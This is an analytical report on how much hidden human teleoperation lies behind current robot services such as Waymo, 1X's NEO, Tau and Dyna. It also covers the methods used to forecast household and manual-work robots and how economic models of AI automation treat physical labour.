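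On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and Waymo later explained that the spike in requests had created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers, and the company temporarily suspended its service in the area. Brooks, who guessed that about 1,000 cars were on the road, concluded that Waymo did not have enough people on duty. He could not tell whether it had more staff it could have called in.

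A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 normally sends one request every five hours, and each request takes an operator three minutes. Fifteen operators are enough. If a power cut adds one request per car per hour, the fleet initially sends 1,200 requests an hour, but the operators can answer only 300. About half the fleet would be stopped after an hour, even though waiting cars send no further requests.

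If that happened for seven hours once a year, the average number of requests over the year would rise by less than 1 percent. A company could therefore accurately report a low intervention rate and still be unable to handle the requests it received that day. It must either employ enough helpers for the worst hour, which lowers *N* for the whole year, or program its robots to do something harmless while they wait. Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

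As in a power cut, many robots in homes and warehouses could need help at once or lose contact with their operators. A faulty software update could disrupt every robot on the same morning, a network failure could cut off operators just when robots need them, and most families want the dishes done at about the same time. Household services may be able to tolerate longer waits for help, because a robot that stops while doing the dishes doesn't block an intersection.

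### Cleaning services and NEO

Fortune noted that 1X's NEO did none of the tasks autonomously when a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tested it in October 2025. A remote operator explained to the reporter that they were working from another room in the same building. The operator ratio in that test was therefore at most one. Token Runner quotes 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, as writing the next day that he hoped to ship "a mostly fully autonomous robot in 2026". By October 2026, 1X's website described NEO as autonomous by default, except for chores that owners book an employee to do.

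If 1X's description is accurate, NEO improved a great deal in a year. But the description would also fit a robot that can do three chores and needs an employee for the rest, and 1X does not give the number of booked hours.

The subscription price limits how much remote help 1X can afford to provide. According to Rivière and Denain, customers can subscribe to NEO for $500 a month instead of buying it. If operators cost $20 an hour, 25 hours of remote operation would use up a subscriber's monthly fee, leaving nothing to pay for the robot. Appointments help because 1X can spread them through the day and keep its operators busy nearly all the time. It can't schedule requests for help that come in the middle of a chore.

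Other companies keep the robot and sell cleaning as a service. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, Reuters, October 2026) describes a San Francisco company's bet that humanoids can cope with cluttered homes, where automation has struggled. At least two companies in the city offer such a service. Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* reports that one, Gatsby, cleaned an apartment for a customer picked at random from its waiting list. The other, Tau Robotics, has disclosed more information.

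Tau opened its cleaning service in July 2026 at $30 an hour, using humanoids that cost $50,000 each to make. Its chief executive, Alexander Koch, said in ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) that AI could not yet fully control a humanoid, so a person operated each robot from a central location with help from AI. In CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, from August, he said the robot could not climb stairs or choose where to vacuum on its own, and that people mostly directed it. He expected to phase out the human operators around 2028 or 2029.

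In November, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarized a test by a reporter from *MIT Technology Review*. On the first visit, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early. Tau's cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl said that heat had shut down the remote operator's equipment, so that equipment, rather than the robot, may have caused the failure. The second visit went better, with the robot working slowly but thoroughly, although it left taps dripping and knocked things over.

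Weinzierl said the robot could now vacuum and mop without human help. It still had to copy a pilot's motions to make beds and fold laundry. This suggests some progress since Koch's account in August, but it is the company's own description and gives no rate.

Tau had completed only a couple hundred cleanings by then, or about 15 a week since the launch. Koch's target is 1,000 a week by 2027. Tau now charges $60 for a weekly visit by two robots or $100 for a one-time visit. If a visit still lasts an hour and each robot has its own pilot in San Francisco, the pilots' wages are probably most of the $60. Tau might accept a loss for a while because it uses the recordings to train its AI.

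Privacy could slow adoption even where the price is acceptable. Butler and colleagues asked 50 people, recruited through a university, what would worry them about a teleoperated robot at home. Unprompted, 44 percent mentioned privacy, 36 percent harm to people or property, and 26 percent burglary. They then tested filters that blur the operator's video or replace detail with patches of color, so that bank statements become unreadable. They found that the filters could greatly improve privacy with only a small loss in performance, and that the loss shrank as operators gained experience.

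Filters may therefore solve part of the problem that ended the Heaphy Project. They also make each request take longer, which raises the cost under the formula for *N*. With fewer interventions, fewer strangers would see inside the home, but a company that keeps the video for training would still have pictures of it.

### Factories and warehouses

A warehouse robot can pick thousands of items a shift, so it needs a much lower failure rate than a household robot to reach the same number of robots per operator. A robot that makes 300 picks an hour at 99 percent reliability fails three times an hour. If each failure takes a minute of human help, one operator can serve 14 such robots. At 99.9 percent, one operator can serve 140. Figures like "over 99 percent" therefore cover a wide range of labor costs.

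The best-established machines fall somewhere in that range. Rivière and Denain interviewed roboticists who put reliability above 99 percent, and possibly at 99.9, in warehouse deployments such as Stretch, a Boston Dynamics machine that unloads boxes. Stretch works alone only while unloading, and an employee has to bring it to the right place. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows goods at close to human speed, needs human help in cases that Rivière and Denain describe as rare. They do not give a rate, and a tenfold difference in it would change *N* tenfold.

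Dyna Robotics has published a more useful result, in which its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human intervention. If interventions come at random and Dyna did not choose its best day, the true rate is probably below one every eight hours. If each intervention took three minutes, one operator could then serve more than 100 robots. Dyna put the robot's speed at about 60 percent of a person's. The robot averaged about 100 seconds per napkin, so a person would take about a minute. Unless the fold is elaborate, Dyna's estimate overstates the robot's relative speed.

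Dyna's robots also folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 percent met the quality standard. These figures are good evidence that the robots did paid work, but they don't measure how often people helped. A robot could reach 99 percent even if an employee straightened out every tenth towel.

Robots need more human help when the job is varied, as Loki Robotics's experience shows. Its one-armed robot has worked eight-hour shifts cleaning offices and campuses for more than six months. Loki says that many unusual cases required teleoperation, and the robot takes about ten times as long as a person to take out trash. With one arm, it can carry a trash bag down in an elevator but can't tie the bag shut, so better software would not remove all the human work.

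The evidence on humanoids is thinner. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims 99 percent reliability at human speed for humanoids that insert connectors into battery packs, according to Rivière and Denain. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* lists a Swiss startup's factory robot that was "teleoperated from day one" and passed 98 percent reliability tests in real factories, but does not specify how much of that reliability came from operators. It also reports that Agility Robotics will place its Digit humanoids in a Kansas farm-equipment factory in 2027. Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, but shipment counts include robots with full-time operators.

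### What undisclosed operators do to forecasts

For most of these services, an outsider lacks at least one number needed to calculate the operator ratio or see whether it is rising.

| Service | Latest information on human help | Change over time | Missing from the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telexistence | Help in about 4% of cases; up to 50 robots per operator (RoboHorizon) | No comparable earlier or later figure | Minutes per rescue; help from store employees |
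| Food delivery robots | Occasionally stuck (Rivière and Denain) | None given | Requests per hour; number of operators |
| Waymo | Backlog of requests during a power cut (Brooks) | Waymo promised updates that let cars proceed more decisively in a power cut | Requests per car-hour; minutes per request |
| NEO | Fully driven in an October 2025 test (Fortune) | Autonomous by default, according to 1X (Token Runner) | Hours of booked help per robot |
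| Tau | A person supervises each robot (CBS News) | Vacuuming and mopping now need no help, according to Tau (Newsroom America) | Fleet size; share of each visit under human control |
| Vulcan | Help in rare cases (Rivière and Denain) | None given | Requests per hour |
| Dyna | None in one 24-hour run (Rivière and Denain) | None given | Interventions at clients' laundries |
| Loki | Many unusual cases teleoperated (Rivière and Denain) | None given | Requests per hour |

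Videos could fill some of these gaps, but Token Runner's count showed that many have no label, and viewers may not see a label even when there is one. 1X marked two scenes in its launch video as autonomous, NEO answering the door and putting away dishes, but the X post where the video got 69 million views had no label in its text. Brooks complains that humanoid companies show autonomous manipulation on film and use teleoperation whenever they demonstrate the robot in person.

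A viewer who mistakes a remotely operated robot for an autonomous one will think that household robots are nearly ready and forecast their arrival too early. The same mistake can also hide progress. Suppose a company films a robot folding shirts in 2025 with an operator and again in 2027 without one. The two videos look alike, so the viewer sees no progress, even though the software learned the job in between. Someone who assumes that every unlabeled robot has an operator will miss the change too. Because unlabeled videos can bias forecasts in either direction, a forecaster can't simply correct for the bias, and the videos lack the information needed to measure a trend.

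Vague words such as "supervised," "assisted" and "monitored" cause a similar problem, because they can describe either a person who watches 50 robots and helps one of them every few minutes or a person who controls every movement of one robot. Humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid home cleaning at $30 an hour* notes that a television report on Tau's "remotely monitored" robots gave neither fleet numbers nor any measure of autonomy. In the illustration above, an hour's work costs $75 with one robot per operator and $16 with 70.

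Companies also choose what to publish, and they have more reason to announce an intervention rate that has fallen sharply than one that has stalled. An average of announced rates would therefore be too optimistic. Publishing a fixed set of figures every month for the same list of tasks would prevent this: robot-hours worked, minutes of human control, visits by people on site, and the number of operators on duty in the busiest hour. A company could release all of these without revealing how its software works.

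## Present forecasts and how to derive one from the record

Most current forecasts of robots doing manual work rest on judgment, because companies publish few figures on how often people help their robots. The forecast dates range from about 2030 to the 2040s and beyond, partly because forecasters are answering different questions. A forecaster can also calculate a probability from the record of failures, but the result for the next ten years can range from about 10 to 90 percent, depending on what the forecaster counts.

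### Surveys of experts

The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), took place in October 2023. It asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues when AI would be able to do various tasks. It covered 39 tasks, and about 250 people gave estimates for each. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

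Four of the tasks need a robot:

- folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee
- assembling any LEGO set from its instructions, with robot hardware not specialized for the job
- beating the fastest human runners over 5 kilometers of city streets with a two-legged robot
- wiring a new house from a one-sentence instruction and the information an electrician would get

The combined forecast gave the first three at least even odds by 2033. House wiring was one of only six tasks with lower odds. It involves drilling, pulling cable and working in tight spaces, and is the only one of the four that makes up most of a tradesperson's job.

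The researchers' dates for automating everything depended heavily on the question's wording. They gave even odds that unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every *occupation* by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year gap. The dates also depended on the question's format. People who named a year for a given probability gave even odds of machines reaching the task milestone within 17 years, while those who named a probability for a given year gave even odds within 34 years.

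Both milestones include manual work, so anyone who cites 2047 as the researchers' date for capable robots should also cite 2116. Most of the respondents were not roboticists, and they answered before most of the recent progress in robot learning.

In *The future(s) of unpaid work* (2023), Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues asked 65 AI experts from Britain and Japan how much of the time people spend on each of 17 housework and care tasks could be automated within ten years. The average estimate was 39 percent. The results came out in February 2023, so the ten years end by early 2033. The forecast could come true without a general-purpose robot, since better appliances also save time.

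*The Future of AI Technology and Housework* (2023), which analyzes the same survey, reports that Japanese men gave significantly lower estimates than British men for 12 of the 17 tasks. The researchers suspected that this was partly because men in Japan do little housework and the Japanese experts took little interest in it. Experts' forecasts about housework may therefore depend on whether they do it themselves.

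### Forecasting platforms and a bank

The forecasting site Metaculus combines forecasts that anyone can submit. In October 2025, Metaculus (2024) showed a median date of August 2032 for a reliable and general household robot, with the middle half of the forecast running from April 2029 to June 2038. Only 53 people had contributed. The median was March 2027 for a machine that matches a kindergartner at building with LEGO, and July 2041 for a robot that changes diapers. A single date for "household robots" can obscure large differences between tasks, such as the 14 years between these two medians.

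Traders on Manifold, who bet play money, were more optimistic. In the market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, they put the chance of such a robot before 2030 at 49 percent in December 2025. The Metaculus forecast implies something closer to 30 percent. The same Manifold market had stood at 67 percent in January 2025. The passage of time alone explains about two-fifths of the fall, because with a constant yearly chance, having 11 fewer months left would have lowered 67 percent to about 60.

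Forecasts about price have moved the other way. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* covers a robot that costs less than $20,000 and can learn new tasks from video. The forecast rose from 45 percent in October 2025 to 74 percent in July 2026. One reason forecasters gave is that many robots already cost less than $20,000. A robot that meets these criteria could still be too unreliable to wash dishes unsupervised.

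Bank of America expects makers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, according to Fortune (2026). The 2026 figure already looks high, since makers had shipped only about 38,000 by the end of September. Fortune describes the household humanoid as "a 2040s story", with warehouses and factories coming first. If growth is steady, the bank's forecast implies total shipments of about 2.4 million from 2026 to 2030. In October 2025, 23 forecasters answering Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected 3.47 million sales before 2031 for domestic tasks alone. That is about a million more than the bank's implied total for all uses, so the two forecasts can't both be right.

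### Levine and Brooks

Roboticists disagree about forecasts as much as other people do. Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor who co-founded Physical Intelligence, said in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his median date for robots that can run a household entirely by themselves was about 2030. He expects a self-reinforcing cycle in which robots good enough to do some paid work collect data on the job and improve from it.

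Brooks predicts in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that the dexterity of deployed robots "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He adds that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to be close to people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems.

Levine and Brooks both have businesses that would benefit if they were right, and their forecasts are about somewhat different things. A robot on wheels with two-finger grippers might do a week's laundry, dishes and tidying in 2030 and still be hopeless at threading a needle. In that case, Levine's forecast about households would be nearly right, and Brooks's forecast about hands would also be right. The π0.7 policy's results with simple grippers make this combination plausible. Brooks's prediction is hard to score because "pathetic" has no measure. A list of specific tasks, such as tying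 shoelaces on a child's foot or finding a key in a bag by touch, would be easier to score.

### Forecasts that leave out manual work

Many well-known AI forecasts do not cover robots. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a panel's forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive. The definition required a system to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every "primarily non-physical occupation", on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A system could meet this definition without any physical ability. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did, the median date was 2050.

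The AI Futures Project's forecasts give much earlier dates and are easier to misread. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" will arrive before 2028. It describes this AI in one place as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and in another as able to automate all white-collar work, which excludes physical jobs such as plumbing and cleaning. The update's summary gives no date for robots, so it can't serve as a forecast of autonomous physical labor, but it is indirectly relevant because such an AI could do robotics research.

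Unlike the old robot forecasts, which were too optimistic, recent forecasts of AI in general have tended to underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18. If robots now improve mainly because general AI models improve, robot forecasts might start to underestimate progress too. But Musk's 2024 forecast for Tesla's humanoid, made in roughly the same period, was too optimistic.

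### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace's method is the simplest way to turn a run of failures into a probability. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of success. The forecaster starts by assuming that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each year without success makes high values of *p* less plausible.

After *n* years without success, the chance of no success in the next *m* years is the average of (1 − *p*)^*m*, with each value of *p* weighted by (1 − *p*)^*n*, its chance of producing the failures so far. The average works out to (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1), so the chance of at least one success is

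*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

If we count from the RAND panel's 1964 forecast, 62 years ago, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/73, or about 14 percent. If we count from 2017, nine years ago, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, the chance is 10/20, or 50 percent.

| Start of the count | Years without success | Chance in the next ten years | Even odds by |
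|---|---|---|---|
| 1964, RAND panel | 62 | 14% | 2089 |
| 1980, Minsky's plan for remote hands | 46 | 18% | 2073 |
| 2012, jump in computer vision | 14 | 40% | 2041 |
| 2017, transformer | 9 | 50% | 2036 |
| 2023, RT-2 | 3 | 71% | 2030 |

The start date matters most because every row records no successes, so the rows differ only in the length of the wait so far. Under this rule, the further wait until even odds is always one year longer than the wait so far.

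Neither 1964 nor 2017 is an easy starting date to defend. The earlier date gives full weight to decades when no computer could have run a modern robot policy, and the later one assumes that the current approach is the one that matters. A forecaster in 2008 could have restarted the count just as reasonably when the PR1 cleaned a room under human control, and anyone who restarts at every promising development will always be optimistic.

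The rule also starts from a strange assumption. With no evidence, it gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and 91 percent in the first ten. Nobody on the RAND panel should have believed that about household robots. Replacing the 1 in the formula with 20 puts the initial even-odds date 20 years ahead, roughly where the panel put it. The chance of success in the next ten years then falls to 11 percent with a 1964 start date and 26 percent with a 2017 start date. The start date matters less than before, but the forecaster has to justify choosing 20.

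An event can happen soon even if the rule gives it a low chance. In 2006, counting from 1964, the rule would have given fluent machine translation a 19 percent chance of arriving within ten years, and it began to spread in the 2010s. This doesn't refute the rule, since events with a 19 percent chance happen about one time in five, but it is a reason not to read 14 percent as "no".

### Counting effort or data instead of years

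A year when ten people work on household robots is a weaker trial than a year when ten thousand do, so a forecaster can count units of research effort instead of years, with one unit equal to a year of work at the 1964 level. If effort never grew, the forecast stays at 14 percent. If effort grew by 3 percent a year and continues to do so, the forecast is 29 percent. At 7 percent growth it is 50 percent, and at 20 percent growth it is 84 percent.

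Growth matters this much because it means most of the trials are still to come. If effort grows 7 percent a year, it doubles about every decade, so the next ten years will contain about as much work as all the years since 1964. The method therefore needs a record of spending or staff over six decades. It also assumes that the thousandth researcher is as useful as the first, which is doubtful if many teams try the same idea.

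Counting hours of training data gives an even higher answer. Generalist alone had about 500,000 hours by April 2026 and had been adding 10,000 a week. At that pace it will record another 5.2 million in ten years, and the formula gives 91 percent. But this assumes that robots lack only data. If they also need touch sensors or tougher hands, as Brooks argues, most of those hours shouldn't count as trials.

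Laplace's rule is therefore most useful as a check on extreme confidence. The long wait alone can't justify a ten-year chance of 1 percent, and a forecast of 95 percent needs better evidence than a large dataset. The rule also doesn't account for partial progress, so its estimate is the same whether the best robot of 2026 fails every chore or, like Figure's, completes 56 percent of its trials in unfamiliar homes.

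### Extrapolating intervention rates

Partial progress is exactly what an intervention rate measures. If the rate halves every *d* years, the time it takes to fall from *h*₀ to a target *h* is

*d* × log₂(*h*₀ / *h*)

Suppose a cleaning robot needs help twice an hour, and a family will accept one request per 100 hours. The request rate must fall 200-fold, which takes about 7.6 halvings. The robot will be ready in just under four years if the rate halves every six months, but in about 15 years if it halves every two years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the halving time, and estimating that takes several measurements of the same robot doing the same work.

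No robot service described here has published such a series. State of AI, a yearly review of the field, lists intervention rates, contract renewals, maintenance and safety as evidence to watch. Its forecasters had been more accurate about humanoids' commercial prospects than about investors' willingness to fund them. They concluded that a useful forecast has to specify whether it concerns technical capability, repeat deployment, unit economics or financing.

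Two measurements are not enough to forecast from. Generalist's average failure rate fell from 36 percent to 1 percent between late 2025 and April 2026, halving about once a month. At that rate, it would have reached one in 10,000 before the end of 2026. But part of that improvement came from changes in method that may not be repeated. Extrapolation can also underestimate progress when a new method arrives.

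### Forecasting task by task

The remaining method is to split the work into tasks and forecast each one separately. The date for each task is whichever comes last of adequate hardware, adequate software and an acceptable price. Tests with a human driver show whether the hardware is already adequate. Rivière and Denain also assess current robots task by task, rating their reliability, speed, cost and ability to adapt. Weighting the tasks by the hours people spend on them gives a curve of the share of the work robots can do in each year. The 39 percent estimate for housework is one point on such a curve.

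This method is most likely to fail when someone combines the forecasts for separate tasks into a forecast for a whole job. Suppose a cleaning job has ten tasks, and each has a 90 percent chance of being automatable by 2032. The whole job has only a 35 percent chance if the tasks are independent, but nearly 90 percent if one advance would solve all ten. Robot tasks share cameras, hands and often a single control policy, so the job's chance is probably somewhere in between. Task lists also tend to omit the awkward parts of a job, such as finding the light switch or deciding whether a scrap of paper is trash.

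For the next few years, task-by-task forecasting is the most informative of these methods, because many chores already have both tests with a human operator and trials in unfamiliar homes. Intervention rates would be more informative if companies published them.

### Whether automated AI research makes the record irrelevant

All of these methods assume that the future will resemble the past in some way, if only in how fast failure rates fall. If AI systems soon do most AI research, robotics software could improve faster than it ever has, and sixty years of slow progress by human researchers would be a poor guide.

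There is good evidence for the first step. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. Unless someone deliberately slows development, they expect an AI in 2027 that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers.

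There is also support for the second step, from faster AI research to better robots. The RoboDojo results suggest that many current robots are limited by their software, and general models can improve robots without being designed for it, as in the HomeBody project. Much robot learning also happens in simulation, where faster computers and better programs allow more practice.

The usual reply, that physical work takes time no matter how clever the researcher, is weak in some versions because many robots can share the testing. To show that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 chores, testers need about 30,000 chores in a row without a failure. At ten minutes each, that is 5,000 robot-hours, which 100 robots could complete in less than three days.

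Other delays are harder to shorten. Directly observing whether a robot hand lasts five years takes five years. Engineers can wear hands out faster in a laboratory, but only if they know what will wear them out at home. A robot that lifts frail people will need trials with them. Simulation is also limited because, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, it lacks real-world complexity and requires costly calibration.

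Simple arithmetic shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose capable household robots would take *T* more years at the old pace, that a share *s* of that time is research AI can speed up *k* times, and that the rest can't go any faster. The new wait is

*T* × (*s* / *k* + 1 − *s*)

For a robot that would otherwise take 15 years:

| Speed-up of research | If 80% of the time is research | If 50% is research |
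|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 10 years | 12 years |
| 10 times | 4 years | 8 years |
| 100 times | 3 years | 8 years |

Speeding up research more than tenfold hardly helps, because the physical share of the work limits the pace. People may therefore agree completely about AI and disagree about robot timelines only because they estimate *s* differently. *s* is probably high for light chores that operators have already done with cheap grippers, and lower for work that needs durable, sensitive hands, although AI could also help design the hands.

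The physical limits most strongly constrain how many robots can be built. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual tasks. A new factory takes at best six to nine months to build in China, and at least two years in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Current output would support about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of it went to humanoids. Hands with many motors could cut that number to a third or less.

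Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well. Wartime production supports estimates of this size. During the Second World War, the annual growth in American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, but building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing still took four years.

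Their estimates assume that ordinary managers and workers run the expansion, and mostly leave out robots that build robots, so they don't rule out a faster expansion under superhuman AI. They also don't affect the date of the first capable robot, which needs no new factory. The objection from automated research is strong for that first robot, at least for light chores, and weaker for robots in most homes and workplaces. According to Brooks, making something work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

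Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* collects forecasters' reasoning about how much employment in one group of manual jobs will change by 2035. One forecaster expects real effects soon because robot makers are targeting this work. Rivière, who also forecasts there, points out that eliminating 7 million jobs would take "a lot of robots". If one humanoid could replace one worker, replacing that group alone would take about a year of humanoid production at the middle of his plausible range for the end of 2030.

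## Physical labor in economic models of AI automation

Most economic models of AI do not include robots. Economists represent manual work indirectly, by assuming that machines learn some tasks later than others, or that cheap cognitive labor can only partly substitute for scarce manual labor. Estimates of AI's effect on output depend heavily on these assumptions. In one model, software that did all mental work perfectly would raise output by less than a fifth, while in another, robots that build robots would double industrial output every year.

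### Manual work as a set of tasks

The standard model comes from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). They divide production into many tasks, such as welding a seam or checking an invoice. People can do all of them and machines can do some. Where both can do a task, a firm uses the machine if

machine's hourly cost / machine's hourly output < wage / worker's hourly output

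When a machine takes over a task, workers lose it, but production gets cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks people still do. People also find work in newly invented tasks. Wages may rise or fall, depending on which effects are larger.

The model does not treat manual work as a separate category. Someone who expects capable robots to arrive late places manual tasks late in the order of automation, and the basic model gives no reason to expect those tasks to be automated in 2030 rather than 2060.

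In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the same approach to factory robots in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the employed share of the population by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. Those robots repeated programmed movements, so the estimate is weak evidence about machines that could do almost any manual job.

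### How scarce physical work limits output

A small example shows why the order of automation matters. Suppose an economy's output is

Y = 1 / (0.6/C + 0.4/P)

where C is the amount of mental work and P the amount of physical work. Both start at 1, so output is 1. If AI raises C tenfold, output rises to about 2.2. Unlimited C makes the first fraction vanish, but output still reaches only 1/0.4, or 2.5. If robots then raise P tenfold, output is 25.

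Without the AI, the same tenfold rise in physical work would have raised output by only 56 percent. Once mental work is unlimited, one more unit of physical work is worth about six times as much as at the start. Abundant AI would therefore strengthen the incentive to build robots, even if it didn't make them more capable.

The ceiling of 2.5 depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. In the formula above it is 0.5, meaning that when mental work gets 1 percent cheaper relative to physical work, firms use about 0.5 percent more of it relative to physical work. Firms substitute mental work for physical work when, for example, they plan routes that save drivers time or design parts that take fewer steps to assemble.

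Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for any elasticity σ below 1. If the work that becomes unlimited accounts for a share *s* of costs, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

With *s* at 0.6, as in the example, the results are:

| Elasticity | Output with unlimited mental work | Output if physical work also rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
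| 0.3 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 16 | 156 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for the elasticity of substitution between tasks and suppose that mental work accounts for a third of the economy. Under these assumptions, infinite productivity in all mental work would raise output by a little under 20 percent.

The choice of 0.3 for the elasticity has some support. Studies of how firms trade off labor against machinery mostly find elasticities below 1. Computers are also far more powerful than in 2000, but their share of US business income has fallen since then from about 4.3 percent to 3.0 percent, as one would expect if more computing can't easily replace other inputs. But this evidence comes from an economy in which engineers were expensive. With unlimited engineering, firms could redesign far more of their work to need less physical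 labor, as cities did when they adopted bins that a truck can lift. The long-run elasticity could therefore be higher than past data suggest.

### Weak links and Moravec's paradox

Jones and Tonetti call the scarcest tasks "weak links" because they limit total output no matter how well the other tasks are done. Based on Moravec's paradox, they assume that firms tend to first automate the tasks at which people are least productive, so tasks that require perception and dexterity tend to be automated late. They think people may still do some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

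In these models, machines improve faster than people, and each task switches from people to machines when machines become cheaper, so the models have no set date for robots. In one version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the estimate for US business since 1950. In the other, the gap is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry.

If wages and machine prices don't change, a robot that does a job today at five times the cost of a person would become competitive in about 45 years at the slower of these rates and 17 years at the faster one. Rising wages would shorten both periods.

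At the slower rate, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. At the faster rate, it approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. The infinite income shows how much the outcome depends on the last few tasks, though it can't be a literal forecast. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) likewise concludes that growth accelerates only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

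The estimate behind the slower version is sensitive to how past automation is measured. Jones and Tonetti measured it by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. If the true rate was half what ChatGPT's answers indicated, their estimate of machines' advantage drops from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. Both versions also use one average rate for all machines. Learned robot policies have recently improved much faster than 9.5 percent a year on some tasks, but one year of fast improvement isn't enough to establish a long-run rate.

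The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) argues that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

Another disagreement concerns workers who lose their old tasks. If 5 percent of tasks always need people and machines do the rest with infinite productivity, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives about 3.6 times as much output, assuming the amount of human work on the 5 percent stays the same. If every displaced worker moved into those tasks and did them equally well, that work would increase 20-fold and output about 72-fold. Manual work therefore limits growth much less if former office workers can quickly learn to do it.

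### Separate physical and intelligence sectors

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, explicitly separate mental from physical work. Their model economy has an intelligence sector, for everything people could do remotely, and a physical sector, for everything that needs a body on site. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, even though they take a lot of thought.

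Kording and Marinescu assume that AI could completely replace people in the intelligence sector, but that replacing them in the physical sector is much harder because robots improve and multiply more slowly than software. They give no date or price at which robots would replace people. The two sectors depend on each other, so extra intelligence adds less and less, which they call saturation.

As AI takes over intelligence tasks, workers move into physical ones. In the main simulation, wages rise at first because the economy produces more, then fall as more people compete for physical jobs. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off instead of falling.

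The physical sector can absorb displaced office workers only while robots can't do its work at a competitive cost. If robots became cheap enough to compete a year or two after AI mastered office work, workers would have little time to benefit from the shortage of physical labor.

Which tasks count as physical also depends on technology. Kording and Marinescu note that technical progress could gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would make it easier to substitute the two sectors for each other. Teleoperation does this directly. A surgeon at a da Vinci console could in principle sit in another city, which would make the surgeon's part of the operation remote work, even though the operation would still need physical instruments. AI that can do remote work could then compete for that part.

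### One scale of difficulty for all tasks

Other models do not treat manual tasks separately. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks all human work by complexity, and machines can do increasingly complex tasks as computing power grows. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) summarizes four scenarios. In two of them, task complexity has an upper limit, which machines reach in 20 years in one scenario and 5 years in the other. If there is no upper limit, people always keep some tasks.

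Ranking tasks on a scale of complexity makes sense for the software half of robotics. By Moravec's account, seeing and moving take enormous computation, so manual tasks would sit high on the scale. But more computing power doesn't make a gearbox last longer. The five-year scenario would require robots to become capable, affordable and numerous in that time, and the scale covers only capability.

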